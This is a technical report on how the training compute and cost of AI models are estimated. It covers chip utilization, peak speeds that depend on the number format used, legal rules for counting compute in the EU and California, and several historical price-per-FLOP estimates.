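OpenAI published both estimates for five systems: AlexNet and VGG (image recognition), Seq2Seq (translation), DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) and Neural Architecture Search, which trained 12,800 networks to find a good design. If the operation count is right, dividing it by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time gives their utilization.

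| System | Hardware and time | Work at full peak, petaflop/s-days | Operation count, petaflop/s-days | Assumed utilization | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2 GTX 580s, 5.5 days | 0.0174 | 0.0056 | 33% | 32% |
| Seq2Seq | 8 K20s, 10 days | 0.28 | 0.129 | 33% | 46% |
| VGG | 4 Titan Blacks, 15 days | 0.306 | 0.099 | 33% | 32% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 16 Titan Xs, 5 days | 0.48 | 0.294 | 50% | 61% |
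| Neural Architecture Search | 800 K40s, 28 days | 94 | 22 | 33% | 24% |

The last column is this report's calculation from OpenAI's inputs. The rates range from 24% to 61%, or from about 23% to 63% with OpenAI's published operation counts. All five are within a factor of two of 33%, so OpenAI's default was good for its time. If OpenAI had also used 33% for DeepSpeech2, the hardware estimate would have been too low by a factor of 1.9.

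The Seq2Seq row is the least certain. OpenAI lists 652 million words, 0.38 billion multiply-adds per word and 7.5 passes through the data, which give 0.129 petaflop/s-days. But OpenAI's published total is 0.085, which would correspond to about five passes. Either an input or the total is wrong. With the published total, the implied utilization would be 30%.

Implied utilization is also weaker evidence than a measurement, because any other error in either estimate changes it. For Neural Architecture Search, OpenAI assumed a round 10 billion multiply-adds for each of the 12,800 networks. If the true average was 14 billion, the implied utilization would be 33% and the discrepancy would disappear. Still, when Epoch AI later compared the two methods on a few models, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

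Some of the estimates depended much more on other guesses. For Google's Neural Machine Translation system, OpenAI knew about a nine-day training run on 96 K80s. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much computation. OpenAI multiplied the smaller run's computation by the geometric mean of that range, √(10 × 100) or about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. Even if the utilization figure were exact, that estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

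Errors of this size hardly affect OpenAI's main result, a doubling time of 3.4 months. The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is about 18 doublings and a factor of three is 1.6, so an error that large at one end of the period would change the doubling time to 3.1 or 3.7 months. The choice of systems mattered more, and OpenAI used only 15. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and about every ten months among the largest models since late 2015. They attribute the difference mainly to OpenAI's small sample and to its fitting one trend where they see two. Carey and other early forecasters had only OpenAI's faster rate to work with.

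### Chips with more than one peak

The GPUs in the table above all predate tensor cores, and researchers trained on them in single precision, so an estimator could look up a GTX 580 or a K40 and find one relevant peak. The 33% default was safe because everyone would apply it to the same peak.

That changed with the V100, whose peak is 15.7 TFLOP/s in single precision and 125 on its tensor cores. Epoch AI uses Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images, as its worked example of a hardware estimate. OpenAI reported that the model took "roughly 2500 V100-days" but didn't give the number format. Epoch AI assumes FP16, because a large company trained the model in 2020, and a utilization of 30%:

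2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

With the single-precision peak, the same calculation gives 1.0 × 10^21. This changes the estimate by a factor of eight, which is more than the ratio between the highest and lowest utilization rates in the table.

An operation count can sometimes show which peak applies. At full speed in single precision, 2,500 V100-days would yield 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so if training took more than that, the developers must have used a faster format.

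The V100's ordinary FP16 rate, 31.4 TFLOP/s, falls in between. Epoch AI's guide warns that tensor cores work well only if a network meets certain conditions, such as having matrix dimensions that are multiples of 8, and that few networks would meet them by chance. It advises estimators to either use the ordinary FP16 rate or lower the utilization. For Image GPT it lowered the utilization to 30%, the bottom of the usual range of 30% to 40%. That reduces the estimate by at most a quarter, whereas using the ordinary FP16 rate would reduce it by three-quarters.

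### Filling in missing details

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually require an assumption about utilization. Like OpenAI, it doesn't adjust for precision. When it has to use the hardware method and a paper doesn't give the number format, it infers the format from the date and the developer. It assumes FP32 for most models from before 2019 and FP16 or BF16 for large models from companies after that, since companies have engineers who can make the faster formats work and bills large enough to justify the effort. The format is harder to infer for academic models. When Epoch AI asked several PhD students how they had optimized their training, the typical answer was "I press the train button and wait". The best guide for academic models is therefore the default setting of the software used, and PyTorch began choosing FP16 automatically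 in mid-2020.

Epoch AI now uses a language model to help record which numeric format each model in its database was trained in. The error rate was only 4% on a test set of 192 models, but each mistake could change a hardware estimate severalfold.

If a paper doesn't name the chip either, the guide suggests using an average peak for the year of publication, taken from 35 papers that did name their hardware. Some of these averages look too high for a single chip. The FP16 average is 420 TFLOP/s for both 2019 and 2020, but the A100, released in 2020, has a dense peak of 312 TFLOP/s. The data probably include boards that carry several chips. Multiplying such an average by the number of chips in a cluster would count some of the hardware more than once.

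When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the undisclosed model's score. This assumes that the model learned about as efficiently as the ones used to fit the curve. Because the estimate is derived from scores, it is useless for studying how scores depend on compute, and Epoch AI advises leaving such models out of those studies.

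Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be, with 90% confidence:

| Grade | Possible error | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | everything reported, or only utilization missing |
| Likely | factor of 10 | number format also missing |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | hardware or training time largely guessed |

MedBERT, a medical model that took one V100 a week to train, is graded "likely". The paper doesn't say which precision the researchers used or whether the tensor cores were active. Epoch AI estimates that this could change the result by a factor of four, the ratio of the tensor peak to the ordinary FP16 peak. If the researchers used single precision, the ratio would be eight. GPT-4 is graded "speculative" because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of how long its training took.

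### Counting rules in law

A threefold error matters more when a model's legal status depends on the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists only two open sets of accounting guidelines as of July 2025: one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and a draft from the EU.

The European Commission (2025) published the final version that month, as part of its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. Its hardware formula is the same as OpenAI's: chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × average utilization. Providers may instead count operations from the model's architecture. With either method, they must count all operations equally, regardless of floating-point precision, and the result must in their best judgement be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European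 Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2025.

One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. The Commission assumes a utilization of 50%:

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

An error of 30% either way would mean a true utilization between 35% and 65%. Large dense models have mostly trained within that range, but recent mixture-of-experts models often fall below it. The 30% margin seems reasonable for a provider, which can measure its own utilization, but an outsider who has to assume a rate can't expect to be that accurate.

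In the formula, the peak and the utilization must refer to the same number format, though the guidelines don't state this explicitly. The utilization should be model FLOPs utilization, because the European Commission excludes operations that a program repeats to save memory. A provider that recomputed every forward pass and used hardware FLOPs utilization would report 8 operations for every 6 that should be counted. The excess would be 25% of the reported figure, which is most of the permitted error.

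For large dense language models, the Commission allows the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens. It defines "large" as having many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Practically every language model passes this test, since the threshold is only about 83,000 parameters even for a context of a million tokens. The test should compare context length with the model's width instead, because attention increases the approximation's operation count by a fraction of roughly sequence length / (6 × width). This was only 4% for LLaMA 65B, but with sequences of 131,072 tokens it would be 267%, and the approximation would miss most of the operations. Developers usually do only a small part of their training on sequences that long, so the error in the total should be much smaller.

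The rules also specify which computation counts toward a model's total. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its total exceeds 10^25 operations, and the Commission includes the computation used to generate any training data that isn't public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The total excludes failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a separate reward model or a larger model from which the new one learns.

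The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* has similar rules. It treats all operations equally, leaves out recomputation and discarded versions of a model, and accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. However, its hardware method multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak and doesn't mention utilization, which would give 2.5 times the true total for a run at 40% utilization. The brief suggests this method for initial assessments, where an overestimate does little harm because it can only prompt a closer look.

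Erben and colleagues discuss checking whether the hardware and architecture methods agree as one way to verify a declared total. A regulator could do this by solving for utilization, as in the table of OpenAI's systems. A total that implied 120% utilization would be impossible, while one that implied 5% might mean the developer had left something out or the chips had spent much of their time on other work.

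California sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes in this count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition contains no formula or error margin and doesn't mention precision or synthetic data. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

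The word "integer" closes a possible loophole. The EU's law defines only operations that involve floating-point numbers, so a developer that managed to train a model almost entirely in 8-bit integers could argue that it had used very few FLOP under that law. Both laws cover FP8 and FP4, which are short formats but still floating-point.

### What a precision-blind count means for FP8 and FP4

A model's design and its training data determine the operation count, so training the same model on the same tokens in FP4 instead of BF16 leaves the count unchanged. A developer can't get under a legal threshold by switching formats, but the switch does mean that reaching the threshold takes fewer GPU-hours. At the speeds NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, 10^26 operations would take about 32 million GPU-hours in BF16 and 27 million in FP8. An FP4 run that kept 16% of its operations in BF16 and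 achieved the theoretical speedup of 2.7 would need 12 million.

An FP4 run of 10^26 operations could cost a bit more than a third as much as a BF16 run of the same size. This weakens one of the arguments Erben and colleagues list for compute thresholds, which is that compute tracks spending, so the rules fall on the developers with the most resources.

The Frontier Model Forum instead bases its rule on capability. It holds that a model's capability depends mainly on the total number of operations, though it acknowledges that the work behind each operation varies with precision. The training experiments with FP4 broadly support this. If an FP4 operation is worth 0.6 to 0.9 of a BF16 operation, then 10^26 FP4 operations produce about as capable a model as 6 to 9 × 10^25 BF16 operations. Counting them equally overstates the run by less than a factor of two. Weighting by bit length, as US export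 controls do for chips, would be further off, counting the run as only 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

For outsiders, short formats bring back the problem that tensor cores created. Suppose the Commission's example model, with its 370,000 H100-hours, had trained in FP8. These are three estimates an outsider might make:

| Peak used | Assumed utilization | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 TFLOP/s | 40% | 5.3 × 10^23 |
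| 8-bit, 1,979 TFLOP/s | 40% | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit, 1,979 TFLOP/s | 19% | 5.0 × 10^23 |

The last row is probably the best guide because it uses the rate NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on H100s. The middle row uses the correct peak for the format but a utilization typical of 16-bit training, and its result is about twice that of the last row. The top row uses the wrong peak, but its result is close to the last row's because FP8 training has so far been little faster than BF16 and the two errors nearly cancel.

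An estimator can't rely on that happening with FP4. The FP4 peak is four times the BF16 peak on a GB200 and six times on a GB300, so the choice of peak matters almost as much as it did on the V100. The usual utilization range of 30% to 50% comes mostly from 16-bit training, and applying it to an FP4 peak would probably overstate the operations severalfold. Until developers publish more FP4 utilization rates, counting operations from the parameters and tokens is safer whenever both are known.

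## Prices, lifetimes and the early dollars-per-FLOPS estimates

Converting a count of operations into a cost requires a price, a decision about what that price has to cover, and a number of years to spread it over. AI Impacts did this for several kinds of hardware in its 2017 page on current FLOPS prices. The page is a useful example because the rows of its summary table are based on different choices.

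### The 2017 table, row by row

AI Impacts gave its prices in dollars per GFLOP/s and assumed that hardware lasts three years, or 9.46 × 10^7 seconds. Its headline range of $0.03 to $3 therefore converts like this:

10^9 × 9.46 × 10^7 / 0.03 = 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

10^9 × 9.46 × 10^7 / 3 = 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar

The table shows the individual prices, with the same conversion in the last column.

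| Hardware | Speed used | What the price covers | $ per GFLOP/s | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, single precision | theoretical peak | the card | 0.03–0.3 | 3 × 10^17 – 3 × 10^18 |
| GPUs, double precision | theoretical peak | the card | 0.3–0.8 | 1 × 10^17 – 3 × 10^17 |
| CPUs | Geekbench score | the processor | 0.71 | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| Google TPUs | "unclear" | probably three years' rental | 0.95 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
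| Supercomputers | LINPACK score | the whole machine | 2.94 | 3.2 × 10^16 |
| Amazon cloud server | Geekbench score | three years' rental | 158 | 6 × 10^14 |

The range in the first row is based on one price, $0.03 per GFLOP/s of peak speed for the cheapest cards. AI Impacts extended the range to $0.30 because it thought peak figures could be up to ten times too high. It didn't apply this correction to the second row, which would otherwise reach $8. AI Impacts also wrote that the cheapest single-precision and double-precision prices were similar, but they differ by a factor of ten in the table. The table is more believable, since AI Impacts noted elsewhere that many of the cards were up to 32 times slower in double precision or couldn't do it at all.

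The TPU row puzzled AI Impacts, which had heard rumours that Google's chips were especially cheap. A reader's comment on its hardware-trends page supplies the likely explanation. Google had just begun renting out a board of four TPUs with a peak of 180 TFLOP/s for $6.50 an hour, and three years at that rate come to

$6.50 × 26,280 / 180,000 = $0.95 per GFLOP/s

which matches the table exactly. AI Impacts had therefore set a rental price beside the purchase prices of bare cards. The TPUs look much cheaper at what they cost Google. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, roughly estimated that cost at $5,000 a chip, which would make the board's price about $0.11 per GFLOP/s.

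The upper end of the headline range, $3, is both the supercomputer price and AI Impacts' 2015 GPU estimate, and doesn't come from any GPU it priced in 2017. AI Impacts kept the 2015 estimate as an upper limit because it couldn't explain why it disagreed with the 2017 one. The range therefore runs from a price based on the peak speed of a bare card to one based on the measured speed of a whole machine, so its midpoint has no particular meaning.

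The hourly version of the range contains the error described at the start, which makes computation look ten times cheaper than it was. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* correctly converts $3 per GFLOP/s to $1.1 × 10^-13 for one FLOP/s over an hour. The 2017 hourly figures would have given 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar.

### Was cloud computing a thousand times dearer?

AI Impacts concluded in 2017 that computing in the cloud cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as using a GPU. Its example was Amazon's c4.8xlarge, a server that cost $0.621 an hour if paid for three years in advance. A Geekbench user had reported 97.5 GFLOP/s for it, so each GFLOP/s cost $0.0064 an hour. AI Impacts put the GPU price at about $0.09 per GFLOP/s, or $0.0000034 an hour when spread over three years.

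The c4.8xlarge has no GPU. According to AWS's *Now Available*, the 2015 announcement of this type of server, it has 18 processor cores running at 2.9 GHz, each able to do 32 single-precision or 16 double-precision operations per cycle. Its single-precision peak is therefore

18 × 32 × 2.9 × 10^9 = 1.67 × 10^12 FLOP/s

or 1,670 GFLOP/s, and its double-precision peak is half that. The Geekbench score was for DGEMM, which usually runs fairly close to peak, but it amounts to only 12% of the double-precision peak. The benchmark probably made poor use of the processor's vector instructions, which do several operations at once.

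AI Impacts thus divided a rental price by a weak benchmark score and compared the result with a retail price divided by a theoretical peak. Changing one thing at a time shows how much each difference contributed. The V100 rows use a purchase price of $10,000 and the $3.06 an hour that Amazon charged to rent one in late 2017.

| What is priced | $ per GFLOP/s over three years | Ratio to the next row |
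|---|---|---|
| Rented CPU server, Geekbench score | 167 | 17 |
| The same server, single-precision peak | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Rented V100, single-precision peak | 5.1 | 8 |
| Purchased V100, single-precision peak | 0.64 | 7 |
| AI Impacts' GPU price, single-precision peak | 0.09 | – |

The largest factor, 17, comes from comparing a benchmark result with a peak figure. The last factor, 7, comes mostly from the difference between data-centre chips and the gaming cards that made up much of AI Impacts' data. Renting instead of buying accounts for a factor of 8, or less if the customer commits to three years, as AI Impacts' imaginary customer did.

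AI Impacts suspected that something was wrong, writing that costs such as buildings and staff were unlikely to explain a factor of 100 to 1,000. It still concluded that the cloud wasn't competitive. Renting GPUs was expensive but not absurdly so, and it suited anyone who needed a chip for a few months. The choice between renting and buying mattered to forecasters because AI developers often rent their chips.

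### The gap from 2015

In April 2015, the cheapest GPU systems AI Impacts could find cost $3.22 to $4.17 per GFLOP/s. Two and a half years later, its estimate of the GPU price was 10 to 100 times lower. It didn't believe hardware had improved that much and attributed the difference to "error and noise", but didn't find the source. Later records also showed prices below $1 per GFLOP/s for hardware sold as early as 2008.

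The two estimates used different methods. In 2015 AI Impacts used only benchmark results, mostly LINPACK and DGEMM, and added the price of the CPU that each GPU needed. In 2017 it used theoretical peak single-precision performance and counted only the price of the GPU. It acknowledged that the measurements weren't entirely comparable but didn't expect the differences to have such a large effect.

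They could have. Take Nvidia's K80, a data-centre card from 2014, which Cottier and colleagues list at $5,000 and 8 TFLOP/s in single precision. By the 2017 method it cost $0.63 per GFLOP/s. But LINPACK runs in double precision, at which the K80 has a third of the speed, or about 2.7 TFLOP/s. If it reached 70% of that on LINPACK and needed a $1,000 CPU, the price by the 2015 method would be

$6,000 / (2,670 × 0.7) = $3.21 per GFLOP/s

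which is almost exactly the bottom of the 2015 range. The method alone changes the price of this card by a factor of five. The rest of the gap could come from the choice of card. In 2017, a V100 cost about 20 times as much per GFLOP/s of single-precision peak as the cheapest card in AI Impacts' data. Five times 20 is 100, so the whole discrepancy could have arisen without any improvement in hardware, provided that the 2015 systems used cards similar to the K80.

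CPU prices appeared to fall almost as steeply, from at least $11 per GFLOP/s in 2015 to $0.71 in 2017, but most of this fall was probably due to a change in the benchmark. The $11 figure matches AI Impacts' calculation for the Intel i5-4430, a $175 processor with a Geekbench score of 15.7 GFLOP/s. That chip has four cores at 3 GHz and belongs to the same generation as Amazon's, so its double-precision peak is 192 GFLOP/s and the score is only 8% of it. Using the peak would have given a price of $0.91. In 2017 AI Impacts also used the version of Geekbench that gave the higher scores.

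In 2015, AI Impacts checked a Wikipedia table of historical computing prices and found that the current price was less than a tenth of any it had found itself. It spent half an hour trying to substantiate the figure. The table gave the cost of hardware that would "theoretically" reach one GFLOP/s, which may explain why its price differed from AI Impacts' benchmark-based figures.

Tensor cores soon made such comparisons even less reliable. A reader commented on the 2015 page that Nvidia's new Titan V offered 110 TFLOP/s for $3,000, and concluded that the price had fallen a hundredfold in three years. But 110 TFLOP/s is the card's tensor-core rate. Its single-precision rate is about 15 TFLOP/s, or $0.20 per GFLOP/s, well above the lowest price in AI Impacts' 2017 table.

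### What the price has to cover

AI Impacts counted only the cost of the chip, but it estimated some of the missing costs by comparing a complete $30,000 server with the four processors inside it, which cost $22,000. The server cost 36% more, and AI Impacts expected the difference to shrink at larger scale.

For AI training, the opposite has happened. Cottier and colleagues found that Nvidia's eight-GPU servers cost 1.54 times as much as eight separate GPUs for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100. These ratios include Nvidia's markup on the server. A large training run also needs a network between servers, which the researchers estimated at 19% of the cost of the whole cluster. This multiplies the price by a further 1 / 0.81 = 1.23, so a V100 installed in a cluster cost about 2.1 times as much as the GPU alone.

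Electricity costs less than hardware. AI Impacts calculated that an Intel processor priced at $5,190 would use $694 of electricity over three years at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 13% of its price. The calculation assumes a draw of 528 watts, which looks too high for one processor and may be the draw of a whole system. AI Impacts got the same percentage for Titan, a US supercomputer. In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown of hardware and electricity costs for training large models, energy averaged 9% of the total. The chips were 44%, the rest of the server 29% and the network 17%.

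A full account adds the building, its staff and the cost of capital. Epoch AI's 2026 model of a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment puts the initial investment at $38 billion and running costs at $0.9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. To spread the investment over time, Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the purchase price that the owner must earn each year to recover the money with interest:

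**capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life of the equipment in years. Epoch AI's factor for servers is 0.24, which corresponds to a five-year life and a cost of capital of about 6.5%. Dividing the price evenly over five years would give 0.20, so the cost of capital raises the yearly cost by a fifth. AI Impacts' three-year life with no interest gives 0.33.

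The assumed lifetime has a large effect on annual cost. The data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. The cost doesn't fall in proportion to the longer lifetime because the owner still has to pay for interest, electricity and the building. Chips seldom wear out in three years, so the relevant lifetime is usually the time until newer chips make the old ones uneconomic to run. That depends on how fast hardware improves and how scarce chips are.

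### One V100, twelve answers

The V100 is a good worked example because its prices and speeds are well documented. Its peak speeds are 15.7 TFLOP/s in single precision and 125 TFLOP/s on the tensor cores, and NVIDIA lists a maximum power draw of 300 watts. Cottier and colleagues found a price of $11,458 in May 2018. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used a round $10,000 and noted a listing at $8,799. A reseller had charged almost $16,000 in early 2018, so the price alone is uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

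The first row of the table below divides the work done in three years by $10,000. The second row divides it by $21,600, which also includes the server and network, estimated with Cottier and colleagues' factors, and about $800 for electricity. The electricity estimate is based on assumptions that the V100's share of a server has a maximum draw of 450 watts and averages 75% of it, that cooling and other losses add 25%, and that power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The third row is based on an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, somewhat below Amazon's $3.06. All entries are in FLOP per dollar.

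| What the buyer pays for | Single precision, peak | Single precision, one-third of peak | Tensor cores, peak | Tensor cores, one-third of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip only, three years | 1.5 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^17 |
| Chip, server, network and electricity, three years | 6.9 × 10^16 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 5.5 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Rental at $2.50 an hour | 2.3 × 10^16 | 7.5 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 6.0 × 10^16 |

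The highest figure is 157 times the lowest. The number format contributes a factor of 8.0, utilization contributes 3 and the cost side contributes 6.6:

8.0 × 3 × 6.6 ≈ 157

The cost factor has two parts. Counting the server, network and electricity multiplies the cost of ownership by 2.2, and renting costs three times that. Part of the difference comes from the provider's profit, building and staff, and from the hours when nobody is renting the chip.

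Of the twelve figures, those in the last column are the most realistic, because a developer training a large network on V100s in 2018 would normally have used the tensor cores and wouldn't have reached their peak. Even these are probably optimistic, since GPT-3, which trained on V100s, reached well under a third of the tensor peak. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about who owned the hardware.

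An owner also has to keep the chip busy. At $2.50 an hour, $21,600 pays for 8,640 hours of rental, about a third of three years. Renting is cheaper for someone who expects to use the chip for less time than that. If an owned chip is idle half the time, the figures in the first row halve and those in the second nearly halve, while a renter who returns the chip pays nothing for idle hours.

Most of the figures fall inside AI Impacts' range of 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^18, but three of the four single-precision figures for a complete or rented system fall below it. None of the figures comes close to the top of the range. Only a cheap gaming card running at full speed could have reached it, and only if the rest of the computer cost nothing.

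A similar calculation is possible for current hardware. Epoch AI's model data centre costs $8.5 billion a year and uses Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 GPUs each. If a rack draws about 130 kilowatts, one gigawatt supports roughly 550,000 GPUs, and each costs about $1.75 an hour to own. At the 34% of 16-bit peak that NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3,

2.5 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 3,600 / 1.75 = 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

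This is more than nine times the 1.8 × 10^17 for a V100 in a purchased cluster, with both chips using 16-bit tensor cores. This ratio slightly understates the improvement, because the GB200 figure includes the building and the cost of capital. The apparent improvement would be a factor of 1.5 over a bare V100 at its tensor peak, and a factor of 230 over a rented V100 in single precision.

### Starting from chip-hours

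Epoch AI has changed how it estimates training costs. Its first method, described in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), divided the operations in a training run by the number of operations a dollar bought:

**FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s / price) × 35% utilization × two years**

For a $10,000 V100, this gives 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar with the tensor peak and 3.5 × 10^16 with the single-precision peak. The study covered only the purchase price of the GPU. It estimated costs for 124 AI systems using the price-performance ratio from a trend line through 470 GPUs. For 48 of those systems, it also estimated costs using the ratio for the GPU they were trained on, and these estimates were about twice as high on average. Epoch AI considered them more accurate for individual systems.

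It also described a simpler method, multiplying the number of chips by the training time and the hourly cost of a chip. It didn't use this method in 2023 because developers published chip counts and training times less often than the details needed to count operations.

Cottier and colleagues adopted the chip-hour approach a year later, with a larger dataset:

**cost = chip-hours × cost per chip-hour**

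Peak speed, number format and utilization don't appear in this formula. If a developer reports using a million A100-hours, the cost is the same whatever number format the chips used and whether they ran at 20% or 50% of peak, apart from a small difference in electricity.

For rented chips, the cost per chip-hour is a cloud provider's price. For owned chips, Cottier and colleagues calculate how much value the hardware loses during the run. They assume that it loses value as fast as newer GPUs improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. A V100 bought for $11,458 costs about $23,900 once its share of the server and network is included. Using it would cost about $0.88 an hour at first and $0.64 an hour a year later. Spreading the price evenly over three years would give $0.91 an hour throughout.

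The 0.14 is the improvement rate for 32-bit arithmetic, and the researchers note that it would be higher if it included gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. When they tried a rate of 0.3, their cost estimates rose by only 30% on average. Faster depreciation makes a run use up more of a chip's value, but it also makes the chip worth less when the run starts, which partly offsets the increase.

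Utilization can also re-enter the estimate when a developer hasn't published its chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues then sometimes calculate them by dividing the operation count by the achieved speed, which requires a peak and a utilization. If Epoch AI originally calculated the operation count from chip-hours with the same peak and utilization, any error in those two figures cancels. If it counted the operations from the model's parameters and data, an error in the assumed speed carries over to the cost.

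Few developers have published enough information to test the method. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from 2022, took 1.16 million A100-hours, and Cottier and colleagues estimated its cost at $2.0 million if rented and $0.8 million if owned. The project's grant was about €3 million and the final run used 37% of its total energy, which suggests an actual cost of about $1.2 million. OPT-175B, a Meta model, took 793.5 hours on a cluster that its developers said cost $2,500 an hour, for a total of $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the ownership estimate $0.7 million. All four estimates were within a factor of three of these costs, with the ownership estimate closer for BLOOM and the rental estimate closer for OPT-175B.

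BLOOM's chips averaged 150 TFLOP/s, so the run took

1.16 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10^14 = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

and each dollar bought 3 × 10^17 operations by the rental estimate, 5 × 10^17 by the grant and 8 × 10^17 by the ownership estimate. With the chip-hours and the speed both known, a factor of 2.5 remains, and all of it comes from the cost of an hour.

Cottier and colleagues found that renting cost about twice as much as owning, on average. That is less than the factor of three in the V100 table, partly because they used the discounted rental price for a three-year commitment. The two approaches gave nearly the same growth in the cost of the largest runs since 2016, 2.4-fold a year for owned hardware and 2.5-fold for rented. The choice matters much more when estimating the cost of a single model. Confusing the cost of a run with the cost of buying the hardware causes an even larger error.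 The researchers estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the training run cost about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity.

### From company spending back to operations

Epoch AI still converts operations to dollars when it has to. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) did so for two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and stated their assumptions. They divided the operations by a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the dense 16-bit rate of Nvidia's H800 (a version of the H100 with slower memory and links), and by a utilization of 15% to 35%. They then multiplied the resulting hours by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A pretraining run of 10^24 operations would cost $1.2 million at the highest utilization and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilization and highest price, or 8.3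 × 10^17 and 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Both are below the 3 × 10^18 at the top of AI Impacts' 2017 range, although the hardware was several generations newer.

Denain and Wu's calculation is careful, but it mixes conventions in two places. For MiniMax-M2, which was trained in FP8, they used a peak of 1,513 TFLOP/s, which is twice the 16-bit peak of the PCIe version of the H100. Their 16-bit figure of 989 TFLOP/s is for the SXM version, whose 8-bit peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s. Using that higher peak with the same utilization would lower the estimated cost by about a quarter. They also give two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks: 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges differ by a factor of three, and so would the estimated cost of that stage.

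For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI avoided counting operations, since it knew more about the hardware. It estimated that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives

63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 = $390 million

Cluster size, duration and hourly price each contribute a factor of about two to the uncertainty, but number format and utilization contribute nothing.

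The final runs behind OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI thinks the company spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. An estimate of a final run's cost thus leaves out most of what a company spends on compute to develop its models. The $5 billion also depends on an assumption about amortization. News reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, with the research figure spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If the period was four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 7%.

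Spending has since grown far beyond these amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure.

These totals are difficult to convert into operations because the price of a chip-hour depends on the contract. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to compute bought on short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and expects to replace the short-term purchases with cheaper long-term capacity. If it does,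 a dollar will buy Anthropic more operations even on the same chips at the same speed.

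## How the first compute-anchored forecasts handled the ambiguity

A compute-anchored forecast compares the computation needed to train advanced AI with the computation a developer could afford in a given year. If the forecaster counts operations differently in the two estimates, the forecast date can be wrong even when each estimate is correct by its own method. Carey's 2018 forecast, which set the pattern along with Cotra's in 2020, used price data mainly for its rate of change and took the cost of a training run from elsewhere. Cotra calculated a price for computation from one chip, including its utilization.

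### Carey's limit on growth

Carey asked how long the largest training runs could keep growing at the rate OpenAI had found. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, or a tenfold increase every 0.97 years. He took two rates from AI Impacts for the fall in the price of computation, tenfold every 4 years and tenfold every 12 years.

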